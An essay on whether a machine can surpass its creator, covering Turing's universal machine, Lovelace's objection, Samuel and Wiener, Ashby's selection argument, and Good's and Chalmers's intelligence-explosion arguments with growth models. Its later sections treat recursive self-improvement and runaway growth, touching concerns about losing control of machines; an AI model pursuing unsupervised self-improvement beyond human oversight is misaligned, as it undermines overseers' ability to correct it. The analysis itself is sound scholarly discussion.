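# Whether a machine can be made smarter than its creator, and what the design of computers allows

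## What the question means and how a general-purpose computer works

Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, people have argued about whether a machine can be smarter than its creator. The debate involves both philosophy and computer science, and it combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a made thing can exceed its maker at all. The second is whether a machine can keep improving without outside help, and whether the general-purpose computer, the design behind almost every computing device now in use, limits how far it can improve.

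Chess offers a small, well-documented example. A software developer who writes on the site Lichess as likeawizard was a mediocre player and mainly wanted to write a chess program that could beat them, according to *The Birth of an Engine*. The first version scored a position by counting the pieces and adding a little for every move they could make. A week later the developer could still win. *Computers are dumb and Chess is hard* explains that they knew the program's weaknesses from writing the code, so they avoided tactics, closed the position and waited for the program to weaken its own position. The advantage did not last. By August 2023, after about two years of work, the developer was writing in *The highly frustrating side of chess engine development* about how rewarding it is to watch a program become stronger than its author. The program, by then called Tofiks, later passed a rating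 of 2000 on Lichess at three speeds of play, according to *Tofiks 1.2.0*.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950) that a machine might well defeat the person who designed its program. The designer knows the machine's strategy and can apply it more deeply, so in one sense the designer can always win. But the designer would need several weeks a move to do this, while the machine needs a few minutes.

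### Smarter in which sense, and than whom

Shannon's designer loses because the machine calculates faster. Speed is the weakest sense in which a machine can be ahead of its maker, because with unlimited time the maker could find every move the machine finds. It still matters, since a mathematician will never finish a proof that would take ten thousand years of steady calculation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, treat speed as an advantage in its own right. More computing power makes a digital system think faster, and nobody can do the same for a brain.

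Tofiks is also a better chess player than its author under ordinary conditions, but it can do nothing else. It outperforms its author because it does better at one stated task, but to be smarter it would have to do better across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction when they decline to call AlphaGo and AlphaFold superintelligent, although these programs surpass people at playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.

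The larger claim is hard to measure. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asks which program is more intelligent if one is better at chess and the other at poker. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he points out that almost any change to a general system improves it in some areas and worsens it in others. Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical score, devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, that averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, giving more weight to simple tasks. The score gives "smarter" an exact meaning, but nobody can run such a test, so any practical verdict depends on which tasks someone chooses.

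"Creator" is just as hard to define, even for Tofiks. Its author first ruled out ready-made opening books, then compiled one from four months of other people's games on Lichess. The idea of counting a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five was already widely known when Shannon wrote it down. In Treat's *Authors of chess engines getting crushed by their creations*, a 2019 forum discussion among chess programmers, Christopher Whittington objected to the word "creation", arguing that only whoever did it first was creative and everyone later follows a recipe. On that view, the author Tofiks has beaten is only one of many thousands of contributors.

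At least four parties could count as the creator of a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text: a programmer who worked on it, a person who wrote some of that text, the laboratory that built it, and all the people whose writing trained it. A model that answers a chemistry question better than the programmer has outperformed the programmer, but it may only be repeating what some chemist wrote. Outperforming the laboratory is harder, since the laboratory can put the question to its whole staff. Outperforming all the people whose writing trained the model is harder still, because the model has to produce something that none of them could. Genewein and colleagues set a similarly high standard for superintelligence: a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

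The remaining candidate for the creator is an earlier machine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, while people chose the goals. An older Claude is therefore partly the creator of a newer one. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. The average speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times with a later model in April 2026. A system can therefore outperform its programmer and its predecessor but not the people who produced its training data.

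### One machine for every program

Whether the computer itself sets a limit depends on what a computer is. In 1950 the word could still mean a person who did sums for a living. The British mathematician Alan Turing started from this meaning in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), describing a clerk who has a supply of paper and must follow a book of rules. A digital computer does the same work with three parts. The store takes the place of the paper, the executive unit does individual operations such as adding, and the control makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order.

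The store also holds the book of rules. Turing's sample instruction is the number 6809430217. The last two digits, 17, stand for "add", and the other eight give two positions in the store, so the instruction means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and leave the result in 4302". Other instructions send the control to a different position, either always or only if some position contains a zero, which lets a machine repeat a stretch of work until a condition holds.

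Computer scientists call this arrangement a stored program. Instructions and data are both numbers in the same memory, and nothing marks a number as one or the other. A program can therefore change its own instructions by ordinary arithmetic. Put Turing's instruction in position 1000 and add three more entries:

| Position | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 6809430217 | Add the number in 6809 to the total in 4302 |
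| 1001 | 2000100017 | Add the number in 2000 to the number in 1000 |
| 1002 | a jump | Go back to position 1000 |
| 2000 | 0001000000 | The number one million |

On the first pass, the machine adds the number in 6809 to the total. The instruction in 1001 then treats the contents of 1000 as a plain number and adds a million to it, which gives 6810430217. When control returns to 1000, the changed instruction makes the machine fetch the number in 6810, and on the next pass it fetches the number in 6811. The program has rewritten one of its own instructions, but this has not made it smarter. These three instructions can add up a list of any length, although a usable version needs a fourth to stop at the end.

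The same arrangement explains why one machine can do the work of all others. Turing showed this mathematically in 1936 with an imaginary machine that reads a description of any other machine from a paper tape and then behaves as that machine would. He gave a simpler version in 1950. If a device moves in steps between definite states, someone can write a table that gives the next state for each state and input. A digital computer that stores this table can look up each step and so reproduce whatever the device does, provided that it has enough storage and works fast enough. Turing called computers with this property universal machines. He concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job, because a digital computer can be programmed to do it.

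A program that carries out another program in this way is an interpreter. It fetches the other program's next instruction, carries it out, and repeats. Much everyday software runs like this. An interpreter for a programming language contains nothing about chess, yet it can run a chess program that beats the person who wrote the interpreter. The skill is in the chess program, so a simple interpreter can still run a highly capable program.

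If every universal machine can imitate every other, they can all carry out the same computations, given enough time and memory. A computer that redesigned its own circuits could become faster and gain storage, but it could not perform a computation that was impossible in principle for the original machine. For the same reason, as Genewein and colleagues note, a given AI system can run on any digital computer that is powerful enough.

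### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

The programmer who wrote Tofiks could beat the early version by knowing its code. The makers of modern AI systems have much less of that kind of knowledge, because people write only part of those systems.

Tofiks evaluates a chess position using numbers in its code, such as the value of a pawn with no enemy pawn in its way. The developer describes choosing these numbers either by intuition or by calculating them from a large collection of games. In a neural network, almost all the numbers are also calculated from examples. The network consists of layers of simple calculations. Each calculation multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule and passes the outcome to the next layer. Programmers choose the layout, and the weights determine what the network does. A large model has many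 billions of weights, which start out more or less random.

Training sets the network's weights. The training program feeds the network an example from the training data, compares the output with the desired output, and works out which way to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. It makes all those changes and goes on to the next example. For a language model, the desired output is the next fragment of a text, mostly written by a person, so the millions of people who wrote those texts could also be counted as the model's creators.

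Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it the desired output. The network tries something and receives a score, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a way to score attempts, but nobody has to know the right answer in advance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. A chess network, for example, can train by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The rules of chess, not the network, determine who has won, so the result is an outside signal, meaning information that does not come from the network's current state.

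Turing wanted his question to cover machines that work even though their engineers, having used largely experimental methods, cannot properly describe how. That leaves room for something like a neural network. But a neural network is still a program on a universal machine. Its weights are numbers in the store, and running it means multiplying and adding. Training overwrites those numbers, as the instruction in position 1001 overwrote the one in position 1000. So any limit that holds for all programs also holds for neural networks.

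### Improvement, and improvement at improving

Any stored program can rewrite itself, but doing so for the better is hard and requires a test of what "better" means. Chen and colleagues include such a test when they define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, as judged by some evaluator. Tofiks shows why the test matters, although a person made all the changes. The developer once added a method for deciding which moves to examine first, expecting stronger play, and learned otherwise only when the new version lost heavily to the old one. The method picked moves sensibly, but it took so much calculation that the program could no longer search as far ahead.

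Yampolskiy sorts programs that change themselves into three levels. The lowest is self-modification, which improves nothing. A computer virus, for example, rewrites its code to escape detection but still does what it did before. The next is self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself against a fixed measure of success, and he expects its returns to shrink quickly. He imagines a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more the gain would be zero. The highest level is recursive self-improvement, in which the system also gets better at improving itself and may replace its basic method several times. In his view, inventing a faster kind of memory would count as this, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 he knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

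Systems in 2026 are closer to the top level, though none seems to have reached it yet. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply Yampolskiy's scheme to current systems, place nearly all of them on the middle level and find none that has convincingly reached the highest. They call the middle level "weak" recursive self-improvement, a label Yampolskiy does not use for it. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and likewise says that it has not reached that point. For doubtful cases, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) suggests checking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

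Much of the remaining disagreement is over what "self" covers. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an online discussion, distinguishes between an AI that trains a better AI from scratch and one that alters its own design while keeping its memories and goals. Its author suspects that neural networks may be unable to do the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a broader meaning, in which the loop can include a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. Yampolskiy calls improvement that runs through several parties indirect, and he hesitates to call it *self*-improvement while the scientists in the loop stay unchanged. Recursive improvement is much easier to find under the broader meaning, but because that meaning includes people, experiments and fresh data, such evidence does little to show whether a closed system, one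 that receives nothing from outside, could do the same.

Yampolskiy's catalogue of obstacles suggests three possible limits. The first would be on what can be computed. Some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence, including the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will ever stop. The second could be on how much information a program holds. Yampolskiy cites an argument that no machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The third could be on how well a program can know and judge itself. Yampolskiy remarks that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a system that grows more complicated with every improvement may lose whatever understanding of itself it began with. It would also have to recognise an intelligence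 greater than its own in order to know that it had built one.

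## Arguments that a machine returns only what its maker put in

An older objection, made since the nineteenth century, is that a machine can return only what its maker put into it. If it is sound, a machine might be faster or more patient than its maker but could never produce an idea that the maker lacked, and those three limits are irrelevant.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace made the classic statement of this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In a passage that Turing quotes, she wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions" to originate anything, but can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

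Lovelace's claim rests on the words "know how". To get a result from the machine, someone must already understand the method well enough to spell out every step. Lovelace suggested in the same notes that the Engine might still compose elaborate music, if someone first expressed the relations between musical notes in a form it could work on. But the understanding of music would be the programmer's. A later essay in The American Scholar defends her view, using her words as a heading and arguing that the limitation is a merit because people do the thinking and the computer preserves their thoughts in a form it can execute.

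Turing answered a blunter version of this argument in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. According to this version, any intelligence a machine shows merely reflects its creator's. Turing compared that to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim a result without having told it to the pupil. A teacher can foresee roughly what sort of thing a pupil might do, but not the details.

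Comparing the programmer to a teacher separates helping to cause a discovery from making it, a distinction the objection ignores. But the teacher had no part in making the pupil's brain, and a critic can say the discovery came from there. A computer starts with nothing comparable, so the comparison works only for a machine that gets something from a source other than its programmer. Turing's report proposed such machines, which would start out largely disorganised and learn from reward and punishment.

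In 1950 Turing answered Lovelace by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark does not rule out a machine that learns. She had described Babbage's Engine as she knew it, and nothing she knew about it suggested that it could learn. Turing added that the Engine was a universal machine, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed. This does not show that any computer can, but it means that nobody can settle the question by noting that the Engine was made of gears.

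Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He expected his critics to answer that the surprise was his own doing and that the machine deserved no credit for it. They would have a point, since people are also surprised by the throws of dice they made and by mistakes in programs they wrote.

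His explanation of why people expect no surprises is much stronger. They wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, a child who had just learned the rules of chess would know the best move in every position, and mathematicians would know every theorem as soon as they had agreed on their axioms. Because people have to work out the consequences of what they know, a machine that does so can give its maker a result that the maker did not have.

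Later in the same paper, Turing compared putting an idea into a machine to two physical processes. On Lovelace's view, the machine responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. The other comparison is to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside sets off a few more and the disturbance dies away. Above a critical size, each neutron sets off more than one other on average, and the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in return, and that a few are like the larger one. He asked whether anyone could build a machine like the larger one.

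In Turing's analogy with an atomic pile, if each idea leads on average to half an idea more, one idea from outside ends up as two in all. If it leads to nine-tenths of an idea, the total is ten. If it leads to one or more, the average total has no limit. So even a machine below the critical size returns more than somebody put in, provided its new ideas are any good. Turing did not offer the analogy as proof, and it leaves open how a machine would tell a good idea from a bad one.

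### Samuel against Wiener

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His evidence was a working checkers (draughts) program from the computer company IBM.

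Wiener explained that the simplest game-playing programs score moves with fixed weights for pieces and mobility, much as the first version of Tofiks did. A learning program also stops playing from time to time to review earlier games and work out which weights would have fitted the wins best and the losses worst. It then plays on with the new weights. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play such a program was markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it. He credited it with originality, both in its tactics and in the way it weighted its strategy.

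Wiener conceded that the list of factors the program could weigh stayed fixed, and that it was clumsy at finishing off a won game because it used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. He also allowed that people may be able, in principle, to understand every part of any machine they build, but said that this might take them longer than the machine needs to act, perhaps generations longer. Originality mattered to Wiener because he was worried about control. He thought that people who believe a machine contains only their own ideas will also believe that they can always step in.

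Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by the programmer's rules.

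Samuel did not deny that his own program had improved. In the same reply he accepted that machines go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and gave the example of a car, which travels faster than its designer can run. He allowed that a program might one day change the rules by which it changes its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one. But he denied that any series of such steps would ever produce a machine with a will of its own, and he was convinced that machines could not exceed human intelligence.

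Samuel's slogan does not support that position. He put into the checkers program the rules of the game, a list of factors and a procedure for adjusting their weights, but not the final weights, which he did not know. If "put in" covers only what the programmer knew, his own program is a counterexample. If it covers the procedure and everything the procedure later finds, the slogan is true of every machine, including one that beats its programmer at checkers. But if the slogan is compatible with a machine outperforming its maker at one task, it gives no reason to expect the machine to fail at others. To show that machines cannot be smarter than people, Samuel would have needed a separate argument about the range of tasks at which machines can outperform them.

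Samuel's argument was stronger on will and purpose. The program did not choose to play checkers or decide that winning was the aim, and nothing in Wiener's evidence suggests otherwise. Wiener used "originality" to mean producing moves and strategies that nobody had foreseen, which a machine can do without having aims of its own. Samuel used it to mean something close to having such aims.

Samuel, who coined the best-known version of the slogan, did not take it as a reason to expect little of machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as a serious attempt to hand over to machines problems that then seemed to require human intelligence, and as no threat to anyone. He never changed his mind about Wiener. In drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings about automation an almost paranoid obsession and accused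 Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Yet in the same drafts he confidently predicted that computers would take over many kinds of work that Wiener had thought beyond them in 1952.

### Ashby's chess player

Neither man explained how a program could acquire something its programmer lacked. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who built machines to study how brains adapt, had tried to do so in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings of mathematicians, engineers and brain researchers. He asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and he ruled out winning by speed. If the designer could look only three moves ahead, the machine was allowed to look no further. It had to win through better judgement, which left Ashby to explain where that judgement could come from.

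Suppose first that the designer writes all the rules by which the machine judges a position. The rules then reflect only the designer's preferences, and the machine can play no better than the designer at their best. Revising the rules does not help, because the designer also decides which revisions are improvements. Lovelace's claim therefore holds as long as everything depends on the designer's judgement.

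Ashby's answer to this argument was to add a source of moves independent of the designer. The source can be random, such as a Geiger counter detecting radioactive decay. Its output reflects no knowledge of chess, but it is also free of the designer's habits and blind spots. Given enough time, it will produce every move and strategy, including ones the designer would never have considered.

Nearly all of these proposals will be terrible, and the designer cannot help the machine sort them, because a mediocre player can hardly tell a strategy that is too deep to follow from a bad one. The machine can instead try the proposals in games, keeping those that tend to win and dropping those that tend to lose. The designer specifies what counts as a win.

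Test results can reveal an improvement that a machine's designer does not understand. A random change to the program might make it win 55% of its games against the old version, leaving draws aside, even though the designer sees no benefit in the change. Over 400 games, the changed version would win about 220 on average. Two equal versions would each win about 200, give or take 10 or so, and an equal version would win 220 by luck only about once in forty attempts. The 400 games would therefore give the machine fairly good evidence that the change helps, which the designer could not have seen by looking at it.

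Two engineers at the conference disagreed. Julian Bigelow had worked with Wiener during the war and then on John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, and Jerome Wiesner was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They objected that a random source adds no information. A machine that tried the possibilities in a fixed order would eventually find the same good moves. A designer could write that program without a Geiger counter, so randomness cannot be what lets the machine surpass its designer.

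A puzzle that Turing used in 1950 helps to settle this. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, then 52, and so on, or pick numbers at random until one works. The orderly search reaches the answer, 81, on its 31st attempt (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 squared is 81). No other number in the range works, so random picking, which may try the same number twice, needs 149 attempts on average. Turing thought random picking was sometimes useful because it needs no record of earlier attempts and cannot get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. Both methods eventually find 81, but neither would work without a way to check each number.

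Bigelow and Wiesner were therefore right about the Geiger counter, but Ashby's conclusion still holds. He had credited the wrong part of his machine. The gain comes from the selection criterion, the test by which the machine keeps good candidates and drops bad ones, and from the results of the games to which the test is applied. The designer has to recognise success but does not have to know how to achieve it, just as anyone can see whether a key opens a lock, even though most people could not cut the key.

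Some information must still reach the machine, and its source matters. If the machine plays against other people, it learns partly from their skill. If it plays only against itself, every result follows from the rules of chess, which the designer typed in. A critic could then say that no new information has entered the machine and that it has only worked out the consequences of the rules. Whether that counts as a gain in information depends on the definition, and there are theorems on the subject. The comparison between machine and maker is the same in both cases, because the machine ends up with a strategy that the maker did not have.

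A more serious limitation is that chess has an unusually good test for choosing between options. There is no rule for deciding which of two essays is wiser or which of two research plans is more promising. If the machine has to use the designer's own judgement as its test, part of Lovelace's cap applies again. Such a machine could still do well, since most people can recognise better work than they can produce. It might write ten thousand essays and keep the one the designer would admire most. But it would have no way to prefer an essay whose merits the designer cannot see. This matters a great deal for the larger claim that a machine can be smarter than its creator, because being smarter covers many tasks for which nobody has a test as clear as checkmate.

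### Intelligence as selection

Four years later Ashby turned his chess argument into a general account of intelligence. Ashby (1956) begins *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* by observing that chance can easily produce correct answers. A child could scribble the trigonometric identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50 to the power 13 possible strings, about as many as the possible sequences of 73 coin tosses. If the left and right bounces of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air were read as a code, they would spell out the identity more than a hundred thousand times a second.

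Nobody credits the air with mathematics, because it spells out every false formula as readily as the true ones. Ashby remarks that a child who learns mathematics becomes less productive and more selective. He thought people admire geniuses for the wrong thing, because new ideas are easy to generate and the rare skill is rejecting the bad ones. On this account, intelligence is the power of appropriate selection, which he measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another.

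Ashby then addressed the familiar objection that a selecting device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He compared this to what a medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys might have said, that no machine could ever amplify a man's power because no machine gives out more work than someone puts in. Yet a single stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because the small power of his muscles controls the release of the much larger power from the burning coal, which drives the machinery.

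A person can select things by choosing what will select them. A gardener, for example, chooses a sieve, which then picks out the stones. Ashby's best example is a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both have selected Green, but the secretary has selected him from far more alternatives. Similarly, a designer who specifies a goal makes a small selection and leaves the large one to the machine.

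The extra bits in this example come from the directory. The secretary can find Green among 50,000 entries because somebody else has compiled it, and would otherwise have to dial at random. An amplifier of intelligence therefore needs a supply of information, just as the stoker's steam engine needs coal for its power.

Ashby accepted this. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, he wrote that machines can be as intelligent as anyone pleases, but that neither machines nor people can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. Bigelow and Wiesner had told him much the same. Roger Conant, who edited a collection of Ashby's papers, concluded in his introduction to *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* and the chess paper that the true designer of a machine that learns is both its builder and the environment that sends it information.

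Ashby's homeostat was a modest working example. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle, and came to rest only when all four needles were steady at the centre. If a bystander upset the connections, the machine tried new settings until the needles settled. Ashby had supplied some 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, but he did not know in advance which of them would work in any given case. The machine found one without his help. A patient person with a list of the settings could have done the same, so the homeostat shows that a designer can leave the selection to a machine, but not that a machine can do something beyond its designer.

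For harder problems, the number of candidates becomes a serious obstacle. A computer that tried a billion random strings a second would need almost 400,000 years, on average, to find Ashby's 13-symbol formula. If the test could confirm each symbol separately, 650 attempts would always be enough, because there are 13 places and 50 signs to try in each. The two searches have the same candidates and the same answer, and differ only in how much the test reveals after each attempt.

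Tests can also do harm. Ashby imagined setting a machine to find a form of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Anyone can state these conditions and check whether a society meets them. But in his design the machine is connected to the real economy and keeps changing it until the conditions hold, so people have to live through every failed attempt. Losing a game of chess does almost no harm, which is one reason so much of the evidence about machines and their makers comes from games.

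### Stored moves and searched moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess in 2008 to explain why the objection seems convincing. Many people picture a computer program as a recording of its programmer's thoughts. A chess program of that kind would store a good move for every position, all chosen by its author. Nobody could write it, because there are too many positions. Even if somebody did, Yudkowsky argued, it would play no better than its author.

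A programmer can write a chess program that beats them by specifying how the pieces move, what counts as a win and a procedure that searches for moves likely to lead to one. The programmer cannot always predict the program's exact moves, because anyone who could would play just as well, but can predict that the moves will be good. The discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, a companion essay, compares this to natural selection, which biologists can understand without being able to predict the exact form of the next organism they come across.

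His claim about the recording needs a small correction, because a recording can beat the person who made it by being quicker or by containing better players' moves. Like Shannon's designer, an author who had spent a week on each stored move would probably lose to the program in a timed game. Stored moves can also come from other people, as in the Tofiks opening book, which its developer compiled from games on Lichess. Unlike a search, however, a recording cannot produce a move that nobody had already thought of.

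Yudkowsky also warned against giving all the credit to testing. If an engineer tests four designs and keeps the best, the test supplies at most two bits of selection, the amount needed to choose one option out of four. The rest of the work went into thinking of four designs worth testing. This supports Samuel, whose checkers program needed only hours of play because he had already chosen sensible factors for it to weigh. But the engineer did not have those two bits before the test, and bits from repeated tests add up. Twenty rounds of choosing one option out of four supply as much as 40 bits, enough to single out one possibility in a trillion. Much of the engineer's good judgement also came from earlier tests that other people carried out on materials, engines and bridges.

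Someone who accepts all this can still argue that whatever a search finds was implicit in the program, which came from the maker, and that whatever is implicit in the maker is in the maker. On this view, the machine has found nothing that its maker did not, in some sense, already have.

Yudkowsky's example of Einstein's mother shows the flaw in arguing that a machine cannot be smarter than its maker because whatever it produces was already implicit in the maker. Pauline Einstein produced Albert Einstein, who produced the general theory of relativity. By the same reasoning, the theory was already in her, and before that in her parents. Yet she could not have written down the equations or answered a question about them, and her son was a better physicist than she was. "Implicit in" here means only that one thing led to another, so the premise does not support the conclusion that a machine cannot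 be smarter than its maker.

Einstein's intelligence was not limited by that of his maker, whether the maker was his mother or natural selection. A defender of Lovelace can reply that Pauline Einstein did not plan her son's brain, whereas a programmer writes every line on purpose. That difference is real, but if the credit for Einstein's brain belongs to whatever shaped it, then it belongs to natural selection, which has no understanding of physics or anything else. Much like Ashby's chess machine, natural selection works by random variation and a crude selection criterion, in its case survival and reproduction, yet it produced someone who transformed physics.

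Einstein's example is good evidence that a made thing can exceed its maker, but it is no evidence that a mind or a machine could have got as far without anything coming in from outside. In developing general relativity, Einstein drew on teachers, books, a friend's help with the mathematics, and two centuries of careful observations of the planets. Those observations included a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury that his theory explained and Newton's did not.

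## The argument that a smarter machine would design a smarter one

Albert Einstein was a better physicist than his parents, but this did not help him produce children who were better still. Nobody designs a baby's brain, so clever parents cannot use their intelligence to design a smarter child. Machines may be different because people design them. If designing machines takes intelligence, and people design a machine that is smarter than they are, the machine should be better at it than they were.

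### Good's argument

The classic version comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

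In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in a step that Good had left unstated. A machine designed by people cannot be better than the best machine people can design, so if it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself.

This step is sound, provided that "people" means the same thing throughout. Good compared his machine with any single person, but a laboratory with a large staff and a library of other people's research would build it. A machine could be a better designer than each member of that staff but still be unable to match their combined work, and so be unable to build a machine as smart as itself.

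Even if the machine does beat the whole laboratory, Good's definition guarantees only that this first machine is a better designer than people are. Its successor, though smarter, might be able to build a machine as smart as itself but no smarter.

### How much better each designer has to be

Chalmers rebuilt the argument as a sequence of machines, each designed by the one before and smarter than its designer by at least a fixed margin. If the sequence goes on long enough, it reaches a machine as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. To keep the sequence going, he needed what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the argument's most crucial assumption and the best one for opponents to attack.

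The total improvement depends heavily on how the gains change from one step to the next. Suppose that a machine with a score of 100 designs a successor with a score of 110. If every machine designs a successor that scores 10% higher than itself, the first three gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, and the total after 20 steps is about 573 points. But if each gain is half the one before, the first three are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and the total stays below 20 points however many steps there are. The table adds a case in between, where each gain is 10 points divided by the step number.

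| Steps | Score if each gain is half the last | Score if the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 ... | Score if each gain is 10% larger than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 115 | 121 |
| 5 | 119 | 123 | 161 |
| 10 | just under 120 | 129 | 259 |
| 20 | just under 120 | 136 | 673 |

In all three columns, every machine is smarter than its maker, however long the process continues. Yet scores in the halving column never exceed 120. Scores in the middle column have no ceiling, but they take more than 12,000 steps to reach double the original. So even if each machine is always smarter than its maker, that does not determine how far the scores rise.

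Chalmers discussed the halving case himself and thought it the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that a 10% increase in intelligence would more likely lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next gain well above 10%. As evidence, he pointed out that Turing was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. He added that the thesis does not have to hold forever. At 10% a step, 49 steps are enough for a hundredfold increase.

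One example is very little support for a claim about 49 steps. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. All three columns of the table begin with the same gain of 10 points, so the first step alone cannot show which column applies. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers infers design ability from intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer.

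Thorstad points to evidence that research tends to get harder as it goes on. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but only because of huge increases in research staff and money, as the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. AI research has also used up some of its easy gains, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A laboratory can make some improvements only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

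The chip example also supports the other side, because the doubling did continue. A growing research effort can make up for harder problems, and machines that do research can supply that growth. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can speed up over time even while each improvement takes more work. But research needs more than thinking. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. In AI, the part that cannot go faster may be experiments, which need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that if extra research labour cannot replace computing power, self-improvement fizzles out.

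Another problem is that "proportionate" has no meaning until someone says what the score measures. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. On a scale that counts doublings of the original score, for example, the fast column of the table rises by 0.14 at every step, so the growth looks steady.

Chalmers avoided this problem by replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. He then had to ask which other abilities would improve along with it. This leaves a gap in the argument for a *smarter* machine, because programs could keep getting better at writing programs without getting much better at anything else.

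### Equations for runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, replace the steps with a continuous process. Suppose a system's capability, I, grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, where a is a positive constant. The exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth, since doubling I multiplies this minimum rate by 2^p. They prove that if p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time of at most I₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), where I₀ is the starting value. This cannot happen if p is 1 or less and the growth rate never exceeds a constant times I^p.

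A system that starts at 100 and initially improves by 10 points a year reaches 400 after 20 years if p is one half, and about 739 if p is 1. If p is 2, it reaches 200 after five years and 1,000 after nine, and the formula gives infinity at ten years. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to p = 1, which gives steady exponential growth. Runaway growth, in the strict sense of reaching infinity in a finite time, therefore needs a stronger premise than his.

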